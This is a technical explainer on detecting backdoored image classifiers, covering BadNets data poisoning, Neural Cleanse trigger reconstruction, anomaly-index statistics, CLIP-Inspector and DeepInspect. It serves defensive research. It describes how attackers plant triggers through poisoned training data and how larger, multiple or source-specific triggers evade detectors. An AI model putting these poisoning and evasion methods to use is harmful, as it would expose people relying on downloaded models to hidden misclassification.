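# Detecting backdoored image classifiers by generating their trigger-stamped inputs

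## Backdoors in image classifiers and the task of finding them

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a list of digits, traffic signs or people's names. A backdoored classifier, which some papers call "trojaned", labels ordinary pictures accurately but returns a label chosen by an attacker whenever a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Training a network takes data, hardware and time, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a trained network. They risk getting a backdoored one because they can't see what went into it.

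An inspector can look for a backdoor by reconstructing the attack. The inspector trains or steers an image-generating network until it produces pictures that activate the backdoor, then examines them for signs that somebody planted the behaviour. The classic sign is an unusually small trigger. Inspectors use this indirect method because of how attackers plant backdoors and how little evidence this leaves.

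### Planting a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out the method that most later work follows. Their simplest experiment used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images and put one bright pixel, or a small group of them, in the bottom right corner of each copy, which is dark in every original. They gave the copies a false label, added them to the training set and trained a standard network on it without changing the network's architecture. Because every copy paired the corner pattern with the false label, the network learned to link the two as well as to recognise the digits.

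The attack worked for all 90 ordered pairs of digits (for example, the classifier read stamped 1s as 5s). At most 0.09% of stamped images failed to get the false label, while the error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points and in some runs fell. A training set in which a tenth of the images were stamped was enough for the attack to work.

Gu and his co-authors then tested American street signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The network classified more than 90% of stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. It also made this mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a stop sign near their office to which they had stuck a real yellow note. They then retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might. The trigger still lowered average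 accuracy, from 74.9% on clean Swedish signs to 61.6% on stamped ones.

Backdoors belong to a wider group of attacks on training data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them from indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, and from targeted poisoning, which makes a network misclassify particular unaltered images. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without the training data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), covers attackers who edit the weights of a released network or flip bits in the memory that holds it, and others who subtly change only the images and leave every label correct.

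### Stamped inputs and attack success

A short formula describes the stamping. Take a clean image x, a trigger pattern t of the same dimensions, and a mask m that fixes where and how strongly the pattern applies. The stamped input is then, pixel by pixel,

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · t

Wang, Yao and colleagues use this form in *Neural Cleanse*, the best-known early method for recovering triggers. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, shared by all colour channels. The trigger replaces the image where m is 1, leaves it unchanged where m is 0, and mixes with it at values in between. For example, if m is 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a trigger pixel of brightness 255 becomes 131. For a BadNets patch, m is 1 inside a small region and 0 everywhere else. Intermediate values are more useful to the inspector than to that attacker, because they let a search adjust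 the mask gradually instead of switching pixels on and off.

The target class is the class the attacker wants the classifier to assign to stamped inputs. In the digit experiments above, each attack made the classifier label stamped images of one class as one other class. Later work more often uses a trigger that sends images of every class to a single target, and Wang and his co-authors assume this design.

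Attack success rate is the share of stamped inputs from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes the target class from the count, whereas Abbasi and colleagues' formula averages over the whole test set. Including the target class inflates the rate. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that did nothing would still score about 10%, because the network already gives images of the target class that label.

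### Why test accuracy reveals nothing

A cautious user holds back some labelled images, runs the delivered network on them and accepts it only if the accuracy is high enough. Because none of those images carries the trigger, the check measures only the behaviour that the attacker took care to preserve. Testing on more images without the trigger does not help detect the backdoor.

A backdoor is hard to detect from accuracy on clean images, even by comparison with the same network without the backdoor, which the user never has. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that reads German traffic signs, using a white square of 4 by 4 pixels as the trigger. The attack success rate was 97.40%, and accuracy on clean images was 96.51%, against 96.83% without the backdoor. The largest drop across their four tasks was 2.62 percentage points, in a face recognition network. In one experiment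 by Gu and colleagues, the backdoor made the network read every digit carrying the trigger as the next one up. The backdoored network's average error on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of the network without the backdoor.

### What the inspector has to work with

The inspector receives a trained network, the suspect model, and has to decide whether to trust it. The inspector doesn't have the training data, the record of the training run or any stamped inputs, and doesn't know the target class or whether there is a backdoor. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, built its TrojAI programme around this situation. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) justify this choice on the grounds that organisations get their models from vendors and public repositories whose training pipelines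 they cannot inspect.

Detection methods differ in how much access to the model and how many clean images they require. An inspector with "white-box" access can read the model's weights and the values in its inner layers, while a "black-box" inspector can only submit images and read the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues assume the inspector has a set of correctly labelled clean images. Many later defences need only a small sample, but some inspectors have no clean images and must make substitutes.

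If the target class is unknown, a method that looks for a trigger aimed at one class has to repeat the search for every class. On a face recognition network that recognizes 1,283 people, the full search in *Neural Cleanse* took 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours in all.

The inspector must decide whether a network is backdoored before anyone uses it. Two related tasks are easily confused with this one. The first is detecting trigger-stamped images as they arrive, once the network is in use. Guo and colleagues point out that a filter for these images has to be fast, since every image must pass through it. Such a filter may also have real stamped inputs to examine, which the inspector does not. The second task is removing a backdoor by pruning or retraining the network. Reese and his co-authors note that removal always reduces accuracy somewhat, has no benefit if the model was clean, and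 may leave traces of the backdoor.

Weight analysis is an alternative to trigger reconstruction for deciding whether a model has a backdoor. It looks for statistical oddities in the network's parameters and needs no images. Reese and colleagues found that it was fast and worked best on small models when the inspector had reference models for comparison. Trigger inversion, which recovers a working trigger from the model alone, needs much more computing. They call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

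A recovered trigger does not prove that a network is backdoored, because clean networks have weaknesses that can look like backdoors. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that fools a model without a planted backdoor, and some such perturbations work on many images. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can also look suspicious. TrojAI had false alarms of both kinds throughout. Its test team tried to make the models accurate and resistant to adversarial perturbations so that planted behaviour would stand out, but could not eliminate the false alarms.

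### Tools for the search

All the methods rest on gradient descent. In ordinary training, a loss function measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer, and calculus gives the direction in which to nudge each weight to reduce it. The inspector reverses the arrangement by freezing the weights and nudging the image. If L is the loss for a candidate target class and η a small step size, one step is

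x ← x − η · ∂L/∂x

and after enough steps the suspect model assigns the picture to that class. To look for a trigger instead of one altered picture, the inspector adjusts m and t and averages the loss over many clean images. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels that means 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values. Images suit this treatment because pixel values vary smoothly. Text comes in discrete tokens, and Reese and colleagues give that difference as one reason why trigger inversion had an easier start in vision.

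An inspector can search for triggers by training a second network, called a generator. It takes random numbers, a class label or an image as input and outputs a candidate trigger, a perturbation or a whole stamped image. The inspector feeds this output to the frozen suspect model and uses the gradient to update the generator's weights. Training takes most of the computation, and each new candidate then needs only one pass through the generator. Attackers have also used generators to save computation. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes generative networks that produce poisoned training images in a single pass, instead of a slow optimisation for each image.

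A generator trained only to make the suspect model predict a candidate class may produce coloured static. A generative adversarial network (GAN) encourages realistic images by training the generator alongside a discriminator, a network that learns to give real images high scores and generated images low scores. The generator learns to raise the scores of its own images. In a search for backdoors, the suspect model's loss steers the generated images towards the candidate class, while the discriminator keeps them close to ordinary images.

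An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original image and the rebuilt copy. Because the code is much shorter than the image, it has to keep the main features and lose much of the detail. Changing the code and decoding it gives an altered but still plausible image, so an inspector can search among codes instead of pixels.

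A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that has been added to real images in varying amounts. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each of many steps. An inspector can steer this process, for example by using the suspect classifier's gradient at each step to favour one class.

A generator's output format limits which triggers it can find. A single pattern with a mask is compact and easy to measure, but it describes only triggers that apply the same pixels in the same way to every image. A perturbation made for a given image can represent any change, since it is the difference between x' and x, but it needs an image to start from. A generator that produces whole stamped images can work without a starting image, but the inspector then has to work out which part of the image is the trigger.

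### Triggers and test collections

Four kinds of trigger recur in the literature:

- A patch replaces the pixels in one small area, as in BadNets.
- A blended trigger lays a faint pattern over the image, often over all of it. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), 115 poisoned samples gave an attack success rate above 97%.
- A warped trigger adds no pattern and instead bends the image slightly. *WaNet* (2021) does this with a small, smooth distortion that people rarely notice.
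- An input-dependent trigger differs from image to image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a generator to make one for each picture, and train the classifier so that a trigger made for one picture fails on another.

The attacker also chooses which images the trigger affects. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes partial backdoors, in which all stamped inputs share one pattern but only those from a chosen source class change label. Partial backdoors and the last two kinds in the list violate assumptions behind the early detectors.

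Three image collections supply most of the experiments.

| Collection | Content | Classes | Image size | Training / test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey | 10 | 28 × 28 | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, colour | 43 | 32 × 32 | 39,209 / 12,630 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 / 10,000 |

These images are small, and success on them may not carry over to larger ones. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences in common code and ran 11,492 pairings of attack and defence. They used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and two datasets with more classes, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but not MNIST. Most defences worked well against the BadNets patch but much less well against the blended trigger, and many did markedly worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The benchmark's five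 scores measure accuracy and how far a defence disables a backdoor, but not whether a method can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. For detection work, the benchmark is therefore mainly a source of attacks and ready-made backdoored models.

TrojAI was a competition to detect backdoored models. Its organisers trained 19,264 models, including about 6,800 image classifiers, and backdoored about half of the total. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software, which the organisers ran on models the teams had never had access to. The early image rounds placed traffic signs on photographs of streets and used coloured polygons as triggers. Other triggers changed the colour of the whole picture, like an Instagram filter, so there was no compact patch for a detector to find.

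## Why a small recovered trigger counts as evidence

An attacker who trains a classifier to respond to a small patch gives it a shortcut. In an ordinary network, turning pictures of every other traffic sign into speed-limit signs takes a large change to each picture. In the backdoored network a few pixels are enough. An inspector can therefore measure, class by class, the smallest change that moves all other images into that class, and look for one class that is much easier to reach than the rest. The argument has four steps:

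1. Planting a backdoor makes the target class reachable from all other classes by one small change.
2. The inspector's search finds a working change about as small as the planted one.
3. Classes that nobody targeted need larger changes, all of roughly similar size.
4. So a class whose recovered change is far smaller than the rest is a target class.

Wang and colleagues set out this reasoning in *Neural Cleanse* in 2019 and built a detector on it. Researchers were still comparing new methods with that detector in 2026.

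### How Neural Cleanse works

For a candidate target class y, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask m and a pattern t that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x')) + λ · ‖m‖₁

averaged over a set of clean images x. Here x' is the image x stamped with m and t, f is the suspect model and ℓ is its classification loss. The second term contains the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of all its values. The weight λ sets the trade-off between them. With a very small λ the search can return a trigger that covers half the picture, and with a very large one it returns a tiny trigger that doesn't work. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class y. *BEAGLE* (2023), a later paper on backdoor forensics, describes the schedule: the weight starts low, which secures a trigger that works, and then rises to shrink it.

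Once the inspector has searched every class, a test for outliers compares the sizes of the recovered triggers. It takes their median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The anomaly index of a class with size s is

|s − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Medians suit the task because one extreme value hardly moves them, whereas a single tiny trigger would pull down the mean and inflate an ordinary standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its size lies below the median. (DeepInspect, a detector built around a generator, calls its own version of this number the deviation factor.)

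Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored networks. They backdoored four of these, a digit classifier, a traffic-sign classifier and two face recognition networks, using BadNets-style triggers: white squares covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognition networks from the earlier Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrains the network. Those triggers covered 7% of the image. All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, while their five clean counterparts were all below 2. There were only five clean networks because the two Trojan Attack networks derive from the same one.

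In four of the six backdoored networks, the method flagged only the target class. In one of the Trojan Attack networks it also flagged one non-target class, and in the face network with 1,283 classes it flagged 23. Wang and colleagues regard these extra flags as useful warnings about classes that are easy to attack.

An inspector can shorten the search on networks with many classes, because the ranking of classes by trigger size settles after about ten rounds of optimisation. After those rounds, the inspector continues the search only for the 100 classes with the smallest triggers and another 100 random classes, which are used to estimate the spread of trigger sizes. On the 1,283-class network, this took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2 and still found the target class, along with nine false positives.

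### Several meanings of "size"

Papers in this field measure the "size" of a trigger in different ways, and which of two triggers is smaller can depend on the measure. For example, two triggers could be applied to a uniformly grey colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with every value at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One is an opaque white patch of 4 by 4 pixels. The other brightens the whole image slightly, raising every value by 4/255. The patch is smaller if size means the number of pixels changed, but larger if it means the greatest change to any value.

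| Measure | White patch | Faint brightening |
|---|---|---|
| Area (number of pixels changed) | 16 | 1,024 |
| L1 norm of the mask | 16 | 32 |
| L1 norm of the change (sum of absolute changes) | 24 | 48 |
| L2 norm of the change (root of the summed squares) | 3.5 | 0.87 |
| Largest change to any value | 0.5 | 0.016 |

The patch is smaller by the first three measures, while the brightening has a quarter of its L2 norm. Nobody would notice the brightening.

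A "small" patch usually means one with a small area, but area is hard to minimise by gradient descent because each pixel either counts or doesn't, so the count has no useful gradient. *UMD* (2023), a later detector, defines patch size as the number of non-zero mask entries but uses the mask's L1 norm in its search. Neural Cleanse also uses the L1 norm in place of area. A recovered mask with an L1 norm of 12 may therefore be twelve opaque pixels or a hundred nearly transparent ones.

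*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) adds a perturbation v directly to the image, without a mask, and measures the L1 or L2 norm of v. This method suits faint patterns spread over the whole image, which an L1 penalty on a mask discourages.

### Whether the backdoor creates a short route

If a trigger sends every image to the target class, then by definition the smallest change that does so can't be larger than the trigger. But this is only an upper limit, and it helps the inspector only if the attacker chose a trigger smaller than the changes needed to send every image to an untargeted class.

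Wang and colleagues tested this by enlarging the white square in the traffic-sign network from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. The recovered trigger grew with the square. Once the square exceeded 14 by 14, the recovered trigger was similar in size to those of the untargeted classes, and the index fell below the cutoff. They could detect squares covering up to 18% of the image in the digit network and up to 39% in the 1,283-class face network. They attribute this difference to the number of classes. When there are more classes, it takes a larger change to reach an untargeted class, so a larger trigger can still be small by comparison.

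The backdoor must also work from all the other classes, because Neural Cleanse searches for a single trigger that moves images from all of them into the target class. Xiang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 networks for each attack. When the attacker stamped images from all nine other classes with a faint chessboard pattern, Neural Cleanse with its default weight found the backdoor in all 25 networks. When the attacker stamped only cars, to have them labelled as trucks, it found the backdoor in 4 of the 25. When the trigger was four altered pixels, also stamped only on cars, it found the backdoor in 9 of the 25.

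The remedy is to search separately for each pair of source and target class, which means 90 searches instead of 10. Xiang and colleagues detected 23 of 25 networks in each of the car-to-truck groups this way, and correctly identified the source class. In their tests, the 90 searches took less time than Neural Cleanse, an average of 698 seconds per network against 912, because each search used images from a single class and finished sooner. A network with 1,283 classes, however, would need more than 1.6 million searches.

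### What size the search finds

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change, so *UMD* runs the search several times and keeps the smallest result. In Neural Cleanse's tests, the recovered masks were never larger than the planted ones. The recovered mask's L1 norm was 12.0 against the planted mask's 16 for digits, 14.7 against 16 for traffic signs, 171 against 576 in one face network, and 311 against 3,481 and 574 against 3,598 in the two Trojan Attack networks.

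The recovered trigger can be less than a tenth the size of the planted one, so the search may not recover the attacker's exact pattern, but the smaller size helps detection. Xiang and colleagues planted a chessboard pattern with an L2 norm of 1.2, about as large as the changes that untargeted pairs of classes needed in the same networks (1.24 on average). The search recovered a fainter chessboard with an L2 norm of about 0.10, and the test caught all 25 networks, even though a trigger as large as the planted one should not have made the target class stand out. The networks had learned to respond to a much weaker pattern than the one in their training data. Whether a large trigger hides a backdoor therefore depends on how much of the trigger the network learns to rely on, which the attacker doesn't fully control.

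A search can also fail to find any trigger that works. For some networks, Xiang and colleagues could not find a trigger with Neural Cleanse that moved 80% of images into certain untargeted classes before the mask reached its maximum permitted size. They excluded the values from those searches because including them would have distorted the median and changed the anomaly index.

### How hard the untargeted classes are to reach

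The comparison works only if inputs need large changes to be classified as any of the other classes. Neural Cleanse's tests support this, since the target class had a smaller recovered trigger than any other class in all six networks. But very small triggers can be recovered from clean networks too.

A tiny trigger can exist in a network that nobody has attacked. The clearest example is in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), where Tao, Wang and colleagues found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels for a standard VGG16 image classifier from the PyTorch software library's official collection. The patch covers 0.9% of a 224 by 224 image and sends 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. By comparison, a patch deliberately planted in another ImageNet network covers 4.6%. Tao and colleagues call such weaknesses natural backdoors and found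 315 of them in 56 downloaded image and text models, with at least one in every model. Many were not small patches, so the total overstates the problem for a test of patch size.

Most natural backdoors have been attributed to the composition of the training data. Xiang and colleagues point to a related cause, which is that some classes already look alike. If a network already misclassifies 15% of cats as dogs, the search can make it misclassify most of them with a smaller change. To correct for this, they measure how the share of misclassified images grows with the size of the change, use that curve to estimate what size of change would produce the existing confusion, and add that to the recovered size. They acknowledge that the correction misses pairs of similar classes that the network rarely confuses.

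An attacker can also defeat the outlier test by planting several backdoors with different target classes. In the traffic-sign network, the test failed once Wang and colleagues had planted separate triggers for more than 8 of the 43 classes. Every targeted class still had a smaller recovered trigger than every untargeted one, but small triggers had become too common to count as outliers. In the digit network, the limit was 3 of the 10 classes.

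### From a low value to a verdict

Suppose an inspector examines a ten-class network and recovers triggers with these invented sizes:

14, 55, 58, 59, 61, 62, 63, 64, 66, 70

The median trigger size is 61.5. The distances from it, in order, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5, 8.5 and 47.5, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 3.0. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 4.45. The class with trigger size 14 is 47.5 below the median, so its score is 47.5 / 4.45 = 10.7, far above the cutoff of 2.

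If the attacker uses a larger trigger, so that the smallest size is 54 instead of 14, the median and the MAD stay the same, but the class's score falls to 7.5 / 4.45 = 1.7 and the inspector misses the backdoor. With this median and MAD, the test flags only sizes below about 52.6.

A class's score depends on how much trigger sizes vary across the network as well as on the size of its own trigger. If the sizes were 14, 25, 35, 48, 61, 62, 75, 88, 100 and 110, the median would again be 61.5, but the MAD would be 26.5 and the class with size 14 would score only 1.2. When the sizes are unusually similar, a small difference can produce a high score. In a clean network with sizes 57, 60, 61, 61, 62, 62, 62, 63, 63 and 64, the MAD is 1, so the smallest class scores 3.4 although it is only 8% below the median. Because the index measures how unusual a trigger's size is for that network, an inspector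 should also look at the size itself.

Each class also gives the test another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose the sizes in a clean network are independent draws from a normal distribution whose centre and spread the inspector knows exactly. A given class then falls more than two standard deviations below the centre 2.3% of the time. For K classes, the probability of at least one false alarm is

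1 − (1 − 0.023)^K

If a clean model's trigger sizes are independent and normally distributed, a cutoff of 2 will flag at least one class as unusually small about 21% of the time with 10 classes and 63% with 43. To keep this false alarm rate at 5%, the inspector would have to raise the cutoff to about 2.6 for 10 classes and 3.0 for 43. Wang and colleagues take an anomaly index above 2 to mean that a class has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. At best, that figure describes how often a single untargeted class stays within the cutoff. The probability that a flagged class has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

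Real trigger sizes violate every assumption of the idealised calculation. They can't be negative, and their distribution is often lopsided. Ten values give only a rough estimate of the spread, which adds false alarms. The sizes also aren't independent, because they all come from the same network and set of images. If the sizes were normally distributed, about 29 of the face network's 1,283 classes would fall beyond the cutoff, but in the clean version none did. The backdoored version had 23 false alarms, which is much closer to the prediction.

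Measured false-alarm rates vary widely. Xiang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 25 clean CIFAR-10 networks. With the default weight it flagged 4 of them, or 16%, close to the calculated 21%. In three other configurations it flagged between 1 and 7. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, tested 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks on each of two datasets. The clean networks' indices ranged from 0.68 to 2.56 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.73 to 23.30 on traffic signs, where the lowest index of a backdoored network was 11.64. Every backdoored network exceeded the cutoff of 2, but the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was only 0.68 on traffic signs. This implies about 47 false alarms among the 50 clean networks, compared with about 4 on CIFAR-10.

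A better test takes account of the number of comparisons. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) computes a p-value for each candidate target class, meaning the probability that a clean network would produce so extreme a value for that class. It then corrects the smallest one, p_min, for the number of classes K:

p = 1 − (1 − p_min)^K

A p_min of 0.023, which looks significant alone, becomes 0.21 in a ten-class network.

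Xiang and colleagues build the correction into their pairwise detector. They take the reciprocal of each recovered size, so that small triggers become large values, and fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the values that are unlikely to come from a backdoor. With ten classes, they leave out the nine largest of the 90 values, since one target class can account for at most nine pairs. The detector raises an alarm if the largest of all 90 would be improbable under the fitted curve. At a threshold of 5%, it flagged none of the 25 clean networks. When they instead fitted the curve to all 90 values, the suspicious ones shifted it so that they looked less improbable, and detection fell from between 92% and 100% to about half.

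### When the inspector does not know how large the trigger is

Neural Cleanse lets the mask cover the whole image and uses the penalty to shrink it. Harikumar and colleagues consider two other ways to handle a square patch of unknown size. The inspector can run a separate search for each size, from one pixel up to the largest patch that would still be inconspicuous, which is more accurate but slow. Or the inspector can fix the patch at the largest plausible size and give each pixel its own opacity, with an L1 penalty on the opacities. If the real trigger is smaller, the surplus pixels should become transparent. They chose the second option because it needs only one search.

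They also removed the loop over classes. Their search looks for a patch that makes the model's outputs for all images as similar as possible, rather than one that pushes images towards a chosen class. On traffic signs, checking ten backdoored networks took about 2 hours, compared with more than 9 for Neural Cleanse.

With only one recovered patch there are no other sizes to compare, so Harikumar and colleagues use a different signal. They stamp the patch on a set of images and compute the entropy of the predicted classes,

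−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of images that the model assigns to class i. The entropy is 0 if all images land in one class and 3.32 if they spread evenly over ten. To set a threshold, they assume that a real trigger works on at least 99% of images. The entropy is then highest when the remaining 1% spreads evenly over the other classes, which gives 0.11 for 10 classes and 0.13 for 43. Backdoored networks scored at most 0.011, clean ones at least 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and 4.85 on traffic signs, and the method sorted all 200 networks correctly.

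The threshold doesn't depend on how the other classes behave, so it avoids the problem of wide and narrow backgrounds. But it still works only if clean networks have no patch that makes them assign nearly every image to one class. Harikumar and colleagues found no such patch in their small networks, which were trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The natural patch in the VGG16 network gives reason to doubt that this holds for larger networks and images.

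### Fixing the size and comparing success

Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate at about 99% for every class and compares how large a trigger each class needs to reach it. An inspector can also fix the trigger at the same small size for every class and compare the success rates. If the backdoor is a shortcut, the target class should be the only one that such a small trigger can reach.

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applies this to classifiers built on CLIP, a model that labels an image by finding the best-matching text description. In its scenario, a customer pays a provider to adapt CLIP to a new task by prompt tuning. The provider leaves CLIP's image and text networks unchanged and trains only a small extra network that adjusts the descriptions to each image. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in that extra network.

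For each candidate class c, CLIP-Inspector searches for one perturbation δ that it adds to every image. No pixel value may change by more than 4/255, or about 1.6% of the full range. Within that limit, the search maximises the average margin

l_c(x + δ) − max l_k(x + δ), taken over all other classes k

where l is the model's score for a class. It uses 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the candidate classes, and takes just 32 gradient steps per class. A class is suspicious if its perturbation has both a high success rate and a low loss. The method expresses each as a number of standard deviations from the mean over all classes, combines them, and flags the model if the highest combined score is at least 2 standard deviations above the average.

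Jindal and colleagues trained one clean and four backdoored models on each of ten datasets. The backdoors used a blended pattern, a warp, a sparse faint pattern, and BadCLIP, an attack that optimises an invisible perturbation together with the model. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, and scanning 50 classes took less than an hour on one data-centre graphics card. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.973, where 0.5 is chance. On the same models, Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.495, and Pixel Backdoor, a newer method that counts changed pixels, had 0.687.

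Their results on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, show why the two approaches differ. Neural Cleanse found a trigger for the target class that worked more than 99% of the time in the clean model and in all four backdoored ones, so only the size of the mask could distinguish the clean model from the others. When the size was fixed, the success rate distinguished them clearly. In the BadCLIP model, the perturbation for the target class worked on 94.7% of images, while the best result for any other class was 28.5%. In the clean model, the perturbation for that same target class worked on only 7.5%.

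The comparison somewhat favours the newer method. Three of the four attacks spread their change over the whole image, which a penalty on mask size handles badly, and the limit of 4/255 is the same one BadCLIP uses. But the method did not depend on that match. The blended pattern changed values by at least 40/255, ten times the limit, and CLIP-Inspector still identified the target class in all ten of those models. As with the chessboards, a much fainter version of the pattern was enough to set off the backdoor. The inspector still has to choose the limit carefully, because every class becomes reachable if it is too high and none does if it is too low.

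CLIP-Inspector made three errors. It flagged a clean model that classifies aircraft types, and it missed backdoors in a texture model and a satellite-image model. Even without a backdoor, models for these tasks correctly classified only 32% to 50% of images from classes they had not seen in training. Jindal and colleagues conclude that the gap between target and untargeted classes shrinks when the classes are hard to tell apart.

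CLIP-Inspector still detected 8 of 10 backdoored models when the attacker knew the detection method and trained the models to ignore slightly altered copies of the trigger. This training also reduced the trigger's average success rate from 98% to 64%.

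## Generating triggers from noise and a class label

Neural Cleanse needs clean images and runs a separate search for every class. Someone who downloads a face recognition network may not have the images, which are private, or the time to search thousands of classes. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) was designed to avoid both requirements. It extracts substitute images from the suspect model, then trains a single generator that turns random noise and a class label into a candidate trigger for that class. As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small trigger for a class is the sign of a backdoor.

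The inspector needs to know the input image dimensions and the number of classes, and must be able to see the model's confidence scores for any image.

### Making substitute images

DeepInspect makes its images by model inversion, which works backwards from a label to an image. For a class t, gradient descent adjusts an image x to lower the cost

c(x) = 1 − f(x; t) + AuxInfo(x)

where f(x; t) is the probability that the suspect model assigns to class t. AuxInfo is an optional term for anything else the inspector knows about the images, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. When the model is nearly certain that x belongs to class t, x joins the substitute set with the label t. In their timing experiments, Chen and colleagues made five images per class, which comes to 50 for a digit classifier and 13,110 for a network that recognises 2,622 people.

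The technique is also called activation maximisation or feature visualisation. *Trojan Model Detection Using Activation Optimization* (2023) traces it to early attempts to picture what the units inside a network respond to. Attackers also use it. In the Trojan Attack, an attacker who has a trained network but no training data recovers substitute data from the network and uses that data to plant the backdoor.

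An inverted image only has to make the model predict the chosen class, so it may be unrecognizable to a person, and a trigger that works on such images may work less well on photographs. In a backdoored network, inverted images of the target class may also contain traces of the trigger, since adding the trigger easily raises that class's probability.

Inspectors who lack the training data have alternatives to inversion. Goldblum and colleagues describe a method that starts from random images and changes them to maximise the activity of the network's neurons. If inspectors can get unrelated photographs, using those in place of the training data is simpler, as Jindal and colleagues do in CLIP-Inspector.

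### Training one generator for all classes

The generator G takes a vector of random numbers z and a class label t. Its output has the same dimensions as an image, and DeepInspect adds it to a substitute image to make the stamped input:

x' = x + G(z, t)

Unlike Neural Cleanse, this has no mask. To imitate an opaque white patch, the generator has to output large positive values where the patch belongs and values near zero elsewhere. It never sees x, so for a given z and t it makes the same change to every image. (Generators that do see the image are the subject of the next section.)

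During training, DeepInspect picks a class at random as t, stamps substitute images and submits them to the frozen suspect model. Three losses determine how the generator's weights change. One rewards triggers that work:

L_trigger = average of −log f(x'; t)

This loss is 0.69 when the suspect model gives class t a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. An adversarial loss is meant to make stamped images indistinguishable from the originals:

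L_GAN = average of (D_prob(x') − 1)²

Here D is the suspect model, which Chen and colleagues use as the discriminator. The last loss limits the size of the trigger:

L_pert = average of max(0, ‖G(z, t)‖₁ − threshold)

This is a hinge loss, which means that it is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. If the inspector sets the threshold at 50, a trigger with an L1 norm of 80 costs 30, while triggers with norms of 50 and 5 both cost nothing. The generator minimises the weighted sum

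L = L_trigger + γ₁ · L_GAN + γ₂ · L_pert

and Chen and colleagues choose the weights γ₁ and γ₂ so that the triggers reach an attack success rate of at least 95%.

A traffic-sign image has 3,072 values, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. The generator needs more layers for larger images, and Chen and colleagues found that training it became unstable and too computationally demanding. They therefore train an autoencoder on the inverted images and put its decoder between the generator and the suspect model. The generator then produces the autoencoder's short codes, which the decoder expands to full size. This restricts the search to patterns that the decoder can produce, and it was trained on inverted images rather than white squares.

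### Looking only at small triggers

Classes that need very large triggers inflate the measure of spread used in the anomaly index, which can hide a class with a very small trigger. Real Statistics' guide *Double MAD* recommends calculating separate deviations below and above the median when data are skewed. DeepInspect uses a variant of this method and, like Neural Cleanse, flags only classes whose triggers are smaller than the median.

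In the usual form of the test, the inspector finds the median m of all the sizes, then takes the median distance from m among the smaller half and multiplies it by 1.4826 to get the spread. The deviation factor of a class is how far its size falls below m, divided by the spread. DeepInspect flags the class if this factor exceeds 2.

Suppose that a ten-class network has these invented trigger sizes:

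14, 55, 58, 59, 61, 62, 90, 95, 110, 140

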